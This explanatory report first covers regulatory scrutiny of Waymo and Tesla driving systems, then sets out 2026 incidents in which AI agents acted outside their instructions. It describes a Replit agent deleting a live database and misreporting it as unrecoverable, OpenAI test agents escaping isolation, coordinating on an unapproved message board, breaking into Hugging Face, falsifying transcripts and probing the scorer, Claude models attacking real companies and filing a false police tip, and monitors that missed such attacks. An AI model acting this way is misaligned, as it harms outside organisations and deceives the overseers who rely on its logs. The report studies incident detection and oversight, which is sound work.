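The most severe response came in November, when California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in one of the main incidents, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101. Another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto,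 2026) quotes the agency's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets as well, although no regulator there had ordered it to.

Two more recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Stephen Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other involved closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. It had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

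In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction made the collision much less dangerous, since an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time, and comparing reaction times doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared. NHTSA is examining that question.

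### The Tesla verdict

The largest award in these cases involved a system with relatively little autonomy. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

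In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. They also accused Tesla of withholding crash data, which their expert recovered from the car's computer. Tesla blamed McGee, who had a foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

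In Tempe, prosecutors charged the inattentive driver but not the company. The Miami jury blamed the driver more than the company but still held the company liable for about $243 million. That award involved a Level 2 feature and was far larger than Cruise's fines, which suggests that the level of autonomy alone does not determine scrutiny. The gap between what drivers believed a system could do and what it could actually do may matter as much. The amounts are only loosely comparable, though, because a jury award to victims and a regulator's fine serve different purposes.

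Tesla has also attracted scrutiny before any known failure. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. No crash prompted the inquiry, which the agency seems to have opened because the car lacks the controls a human driver would need.

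### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars appear to have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024). Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, or about 80% fewer. They had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.68 for human drivers, or 55% fewer.

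The injury comparison depends partly on an adjustment. Waymo has to report almost every crash, but human drivers often don't call the police, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The researchers raised the human rate to allow for this. Undoing the adjustment would lower it to about

2.80 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.9

injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower, so the adjustment affects the size of the advantage more than its existence.

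A later study by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Rivers mentions a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. They found two bodily injury claims (about 0.08 per million miles), compared with the 26 they would expect from human drivers over that distance (1.03 per million miles). The study did not rely on police reports, and the result was similar in a comparison with only newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. But liability claims mostly cover crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible, and Waymo helped write the study.

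Critics reasonably object that Waymo's employees chose the methods in much of this research and that outsiders depend on the company for mileage figures. They also object that the average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A robotaxi could beat that average and still be worse than a sober professional. These objections make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably don't overturn the basic result, since the gap is large and both crash reports and insurance claims support it.

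Deaths are harder to compare. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Human driving in the US then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, the probability of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles would be e^(−1.09*m*). Setting this equal to 5% gives

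*m* = ln(20) / 1.09 ≈ 2.75

or 275 million miles. With a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Developers also update their software along the way, so the cars that drove the first miles may behave differently from those that drove the last.

Past averages are also a weak guide to new conditions. Both of Kusano and colleagues' studies measured driving on ordinary streets, so they provide little evidence of how Waymo's cars handle a closed freeway lane. Crash rates also leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and the serious harm a robotaxi may cause by delaying an ambulance. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA demanded quick action on a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA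 Says* (2026).

### Why safer cars still draw scrutiny

Even if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on average, particular failures can still deserve investigation. NHTSA's legal task is to find defects that create an unreasonable risk, and a low overall crash rate does not excuse a defect.

Waymo also reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about 4.5 times as many as it recalled in November 2026. If the rate per vehicle stayed the same, the larger fleet would have roughly 49 closed-lane incidents in about 40 days, compared with the 11 Waymo counted. The public would probably notice the extra incidents more readily than the injuries that safer driving had prevented.

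State school transport officials estimate that human drivers in the United States also pass school buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year. Those estimates aren't enough to determine whether Waymo cars do better or worse per bus encountered. Investigators can infer little about other drivers from one person's mistake, but thousands of Waymo cars run much the same software, so when one drives past a stopped bus, there is good reason to suspect that the others would too.

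## Case reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions

The owner of a computer system may not notice when an AI agent breaks into it, so most of what the public knows about agents that went beyond their instructions comes from the companies that ran them. Much of this information has come out since July 2026, when one break-in prompted developers to search their old records.

### A deleted database

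One of the best-known earlier cases happened in ordinary use. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people program by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin posted about it publicly, and Replit's chief executive apologised within days and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

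When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its actions whether or not it is true. The lack of separation between test and live data is a better-supported explanation of why one bad action did so much damage.

Lemkin had chosen to use the agent and could see on screen what it had done. In the main cases of 2026, agents affected organisations that had no part in running them.

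### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its products, to measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or to other agents. Agents got around both restrictions by misusing a supporting service that they shared.

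Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to its records but could redact what they published.

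According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before this happened:

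- On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
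- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out the supporting service, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it as an administrator. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board.

Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

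Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to notice agents attacking its own systems. While investigating this on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff had first seen the message board.

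OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but people also received the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. So it could matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Why the agents attacked

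OpenAI puts much of the blame on tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer it allowed them to work, and an agent with a hopeless task has a reason to keep going until its time runs out.

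Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed old records and found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed the systems around them more and more often.

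The third part of OpenAI's explanation is that agents took on goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments that might help the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly joined it, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

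The 90% figure probably overstates the influence of the messages. Many agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so they were not a typical group. A fair test would show the same messages to agents with solvable tasks and see how many join.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted clues about the automated scorer, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had arrived at an answer. The second account is more worrying for human oversight because it describes an effort to deceive a check. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, however, the agents' reasoning was about the automated scorer, not people.

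Both accounts depend on transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. Agents also tried to falsify these transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different sets of records, but this should be clarified because the logs are the main evidence.

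OpenAI's timeline gives some reason to doubt its claim that the incident was an outlier that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. The agent that first tried to break into the supporting service, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files. OpenAI acknowledges that missing files and faulty tasks are common in large training runs, so at least part of the combination was routine.

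### Anthropic's intrusions and its change of explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which ended with a Claude model inside a real organisation's systems. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

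In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

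None of the victims had noticed the hacks. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Anthropic had yet to contact one of them when the article came out.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. The models had been wrong about where they were, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

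By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of the attacks. It now attributed them to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The new explanation rests partly on experiments. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw at points in the original run, then restarted the model from those points. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system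 was real than the model had been during the attack.

The experiments also cast doubt on the most encouraging part of the July account, the research model's decision to stop its attack. When researchers restarted the model from the same situation, it usually continued, so the decision may have been chance. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better in its reruns. It had originally known that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

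The September account is more credible than the July one because it is an admission against Anthropic's interest. The operational explanation is still partly right, because the configuration error explains how the models could reach real companies. Biased reasoning and recklessness explain why the models attacked those companies. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

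How often a model behaves this way depends heavily on the situation. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so they could behave better or worse on a real network.

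Anthropic's first search had also missed a case, a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

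The search was large, but it relied on a model to evaluate other models. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the attacker's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A reviewing model with the same weakness could miss similar cases, however many transcripts it processed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator. On 4 August 2026 AISI reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). If those 43 runs were part of the 122, only one of the other 79 included unsanctioned actions.

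As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in this test. This was AISI's normal practice, which it has since ended. Anthropic's original defence of its own models, that they had been told there was no internet, therefore does little to explain this case.

The case also shows that outside scrutiny, though a response to failures, can put people at risk. AISI was acting on the public's behalf when its examination of the model exposed outsiders to harm. The institute then published the incident itself, so the public did not have to rely on the developer to learn of it.

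### The Australian Medicare portal

An AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website, although it had not been asked to attack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then obtained both public and non-public files from a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

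OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach.

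The documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of the company's response. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the breach. The apology refers to Australian government websites in the plural.

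This is one of the better-documented cases because the emails come from the organisation that suffered the breach and were not written for the public. They show delays on both sides, though OpenAI's was longer. They contain less about why the agent acted as it did, because OpenAI has the records of the agent's reasoning.

As in the Cruise case, officials objected to the company's conduct after the event as well as to the event itself. The breach contributed to a government plan for a new regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It is hard to say how much of that plan was due to the agent's autonomy, the slow notification, or the government's existing desire for AI legislation.

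### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Some of Anthropic's other cases required no technical skill. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was running an automated exercise that had it visit random web pages, think of a task for each one and carry it out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

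Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but did not rule out sending forms. Whether the model disobeyed therefore depends on whether a false murder tip is destructive. Most people would probably say it is, because it could send detectives after an innocent person. Still, explicitly banning the model from submitting forms would have been a simple precaution.

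The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as one of several kinds of misbehaviour. In other cases, models ran commands on outside servers, obtained data that required payment or a key, or got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions.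 It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. This makes its judgement difficult for others to check.

A Claude model sent one of its 20 visa applications to the State Department in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). By August, Anthropic had already begun reviewing its cybersecurity tests (on 23 July) and promised to extend its monitoring (on 30 July). That review was prompted by break-ins, and it evidently did not prevent a different mistake in another kind of exercise. By October, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

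### When people order the attack

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an espionage campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. That campaign was misuse because people directed it, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The distinction affects how a developer can respond. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts and look for similar customers. OpenAI was operating the agents itself, so stricter checks on customers would not have helped. Its remedies were better isolation, different training and a readiness to stop tests.

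To the victim, an intrusion caused by an AI test can look like a criminal attack. Hugging Face knew that someone had taken its credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies had to compare Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's to establish that a test had caused the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept poor records or stayed silent, the public might have taken the incident for an ordinary criminal attack.

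### Tests without the usual safeguards

Apart from the Replit deletion, the cases where agents acted against their operators' wishes come mainly from testing and training. In the cybersecurity tests, the models had instructions to attack something and lacked protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody asks for a cyberattack.

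Both developers have tried to show that their usual safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software its products use. Anthropic found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three intrusions it reported in July. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

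These results are plausible and suggest that a count of test incidents would exaggerate the danger to customers. But the companies ran the experiments themselves, after they knew which behaviour to look for, and a filter that passes such a test may still miss a new attack.

The victims also weren't customers. A safeguard that works only in finished products doesn't protect a hospital, police force or software company from an unreleased model in a laboratory. The safety of a developer's research matters as much to these outsiders as the safety of its products. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases are important because neither began with an instruction to attack, although the Medicare agent lacked some of the usual safeguards.

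The cases fit the idea that less supervision allows larger failures. In each run that ended in an intrusion, Anthropic's agents worked for about 10 to 34 hours without anyone approving their actions. A person who checked the work every hour would probably have noticed an attack on a real company. The agents' capability also mattered, since a weaker agent with the same freedom might have achieved nothing in 34 hours.

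### How long disclosure took

In the table, the time to detection starts at the event, and the times in the last two columns start at detection. For Hugging Face, the times in the last two columns start at OpenAI's alert of 19 July.

| Event | Who detected it | Time to detection | Time to telling those affected | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | The user | About a day | None (the user was the one affected) | Within days |
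| Intrusion by early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Anthropic | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks | Less than 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's three other intrusions, the earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days; longer for one organisation | 6 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days; 8 days for OpenAI | 1 day | 2 days |
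| False police tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days | About a week | 11 days |

In most of the 2026 cases, developers took much longer to detect what their agents had done than to disclose it. They already had the records, but nobody had read them closely enough. Of the affected organisations in the table for 2026, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed an intrusion itself. The others heard from the company responsible weeks or months later.

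The true delays are probably longer than these. The table includes only detected cases, so an intrusion from early 2026 that nobody has found yet is missing from the average. The long delays from January and April came to light only because developers reviewed old transcripts, and a developer that has never done this would have no such cases to report.

OpenAI's two cases also suggest that a developer moves faster when the victim already knows. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in two days after its own alert and five days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The Australian agency had not noticed the Medicare portal breach, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the agency about it. OpenAI may also have moved faster on the Hugging Face attack because it was far more serious, and slower on the Medicare breach because it was one finding in a review of billions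 of runs. But OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and could have emailed the agency before finishing the review.

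## Independent investigators and evaluators inside AI companies

The Hugging Face break-in is one of the few cases of 2026 in which the public does not rely entirely on the account of the company that ran the agents. On 29 July, 13 days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders read its agents' records on its premises. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices for longer periods. What these outsiders can establish depends heavily on what the company lets them see and publish.

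### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data. In total, they spent six days there, obtained about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

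The return visits substantially improved the report. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample left out agents that saw the message board but did nothing to Hugging Face, so it couldn't show what share of the agents that saw the board joined the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts. This larger set made it possible to estimate that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack.

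The investigators also learned on the third visit that a name they had taken for a phase of a project usually referred to the agent assigning work to hundreds of other agents. A report written after two days would probably have missed the main organiser.

To check that they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much more precise figure. Even if they had traced all 100, agents whose transcripts they lacked could have written up to 3% of the board's roughly 63,000 text messages, or about 1,900, at 95% confidence. That coverage is enough for the overall account, although an important agent could still be missing.

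### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed a day earlier for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

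The dates exclude the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Their report therefore describes one attack in detail but cannot be used to test OpenAI's claim that the attack was an outlier.

Several of OpenAI's other claims also remain unchecked. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training had rewarded cheating comes only from OpenAI. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it, so their report on the same incident is not confirmation of OpenAI's.

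The investigators couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most informative kind of experiment, which is to restart the model from points in the attack with altered evidence. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 after that model's own attack, the results led the company to abandon its first explanation. Without such tests, the account of why OpenAI's agents attacked depends on what they wrote at the time, and agents' written reasoning is an imperfect guide to their behaviour.

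OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so the public version of the report paraphrases the rest of the more than 100 extracts in the private version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say they mention every redaction that was important to their conclusions. The redaction about training probably matters most to readers, because training is one of the most likely places to find a cause.

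### Who read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Suppose that each of the 1,300 had two million tokens and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Together they would contain

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ≈ 1.95 billion words

Reading them at 250 words a minute would take a person about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents.

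Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI agents that the investigators used could also be too charitable. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the summary, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

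Wijk and colleagues never caught the model lying, but they cannot rule it out. The simplest facts, such as the number of transcripts or the contents of a quoted message, are still fairly reliable. Percentages that required a model to judge what an agent was doing are less certain, as are anecdotes that nobody checked against the full transcript. A model from another developer might not have shared Sol's biases, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

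The transcripts were also unreliable because some agents had falsified parts of them. The search found clear evidence of falsification in 96 transcripts and missed at least one other. In a typical case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Such tests are easy to spot, but a serious attempt to conceal something would be designed to leave no trace. The investigators argue that if agents had progressed to serious concealment, the search would probably have found some attempts of intermediate sophistication. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI agents used in the search would have noticed those attempts.

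The messages carry a similar risk, because agents could have altered them before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board. The investigators think this kind of tampering is unlikely, since they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. Hugging Face's records also offer some outside confirmation, as it reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

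### The objection that OpenAI set the terms

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, and other critics objected that the company under investigation had set the terms. It had chosen the period, could reject any question, supplied the evidence and could edit the result. A company in that position can steer an honest investigator away from the worst problems without asking the investigator to say anything false.

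The investigators reply that OpenAI volunteered, answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked. They consider this an excellent precedent and set out the limits so that readers could allow for them. They also acknowledge a conflict, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

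The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and it contradicts the company's view that the agents were mainly seeking solutions to their tasks. The investigators therefore probably didn't just write what OpenAI wanted. But investigators who depend on the company to invite them back have a reason to go easy on it, even if they say so openly. The report is strongest on what the agents did and provides little evidence about whether OpenAI managed them responsibly.

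Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as its authors. That seems overstated, since readers cannot search the transcripts, and the investigators did not publish the prompts they gave their AI agents.

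### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework by Ezell and colleagues, divides the possible causes of an incident into three types. System factors include how developers trained the model and what standing instructions they gave it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any misleading text the agent came across. Cognitive errors are faults in a particular run, such as misunderstanding a request.

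To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation (ideally with access to the system itself) and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

The team at OpenAI had most of the logs and learned the workings of the agents' main tool, a store of software packages that did not keep its users' activity separate. The report is therefore informative about the agents' circumstances and reasoning. The team had much less information about training and no access to the main model, so it could say little about system factors. The logs also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct, and some activity was missing because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it.

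Outsiders may also arrive too late. They have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three general reasons for working inside developers:

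- A model can do serious harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.
- Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, which makes good behaviour there harder to interpret.

Apollo Research stands to benefit from this conclusion because it wants to be such an evaluator. But the first two reasons fit OpenAI's case well. Someone who tested only the finished GPT-5.6 Sol would not have learned about an alert that staff dismissed in June.

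### Evaluators with a desk

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. The attack seems to have sped up an existing practice. METR had published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, nine months before the attack. Later, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

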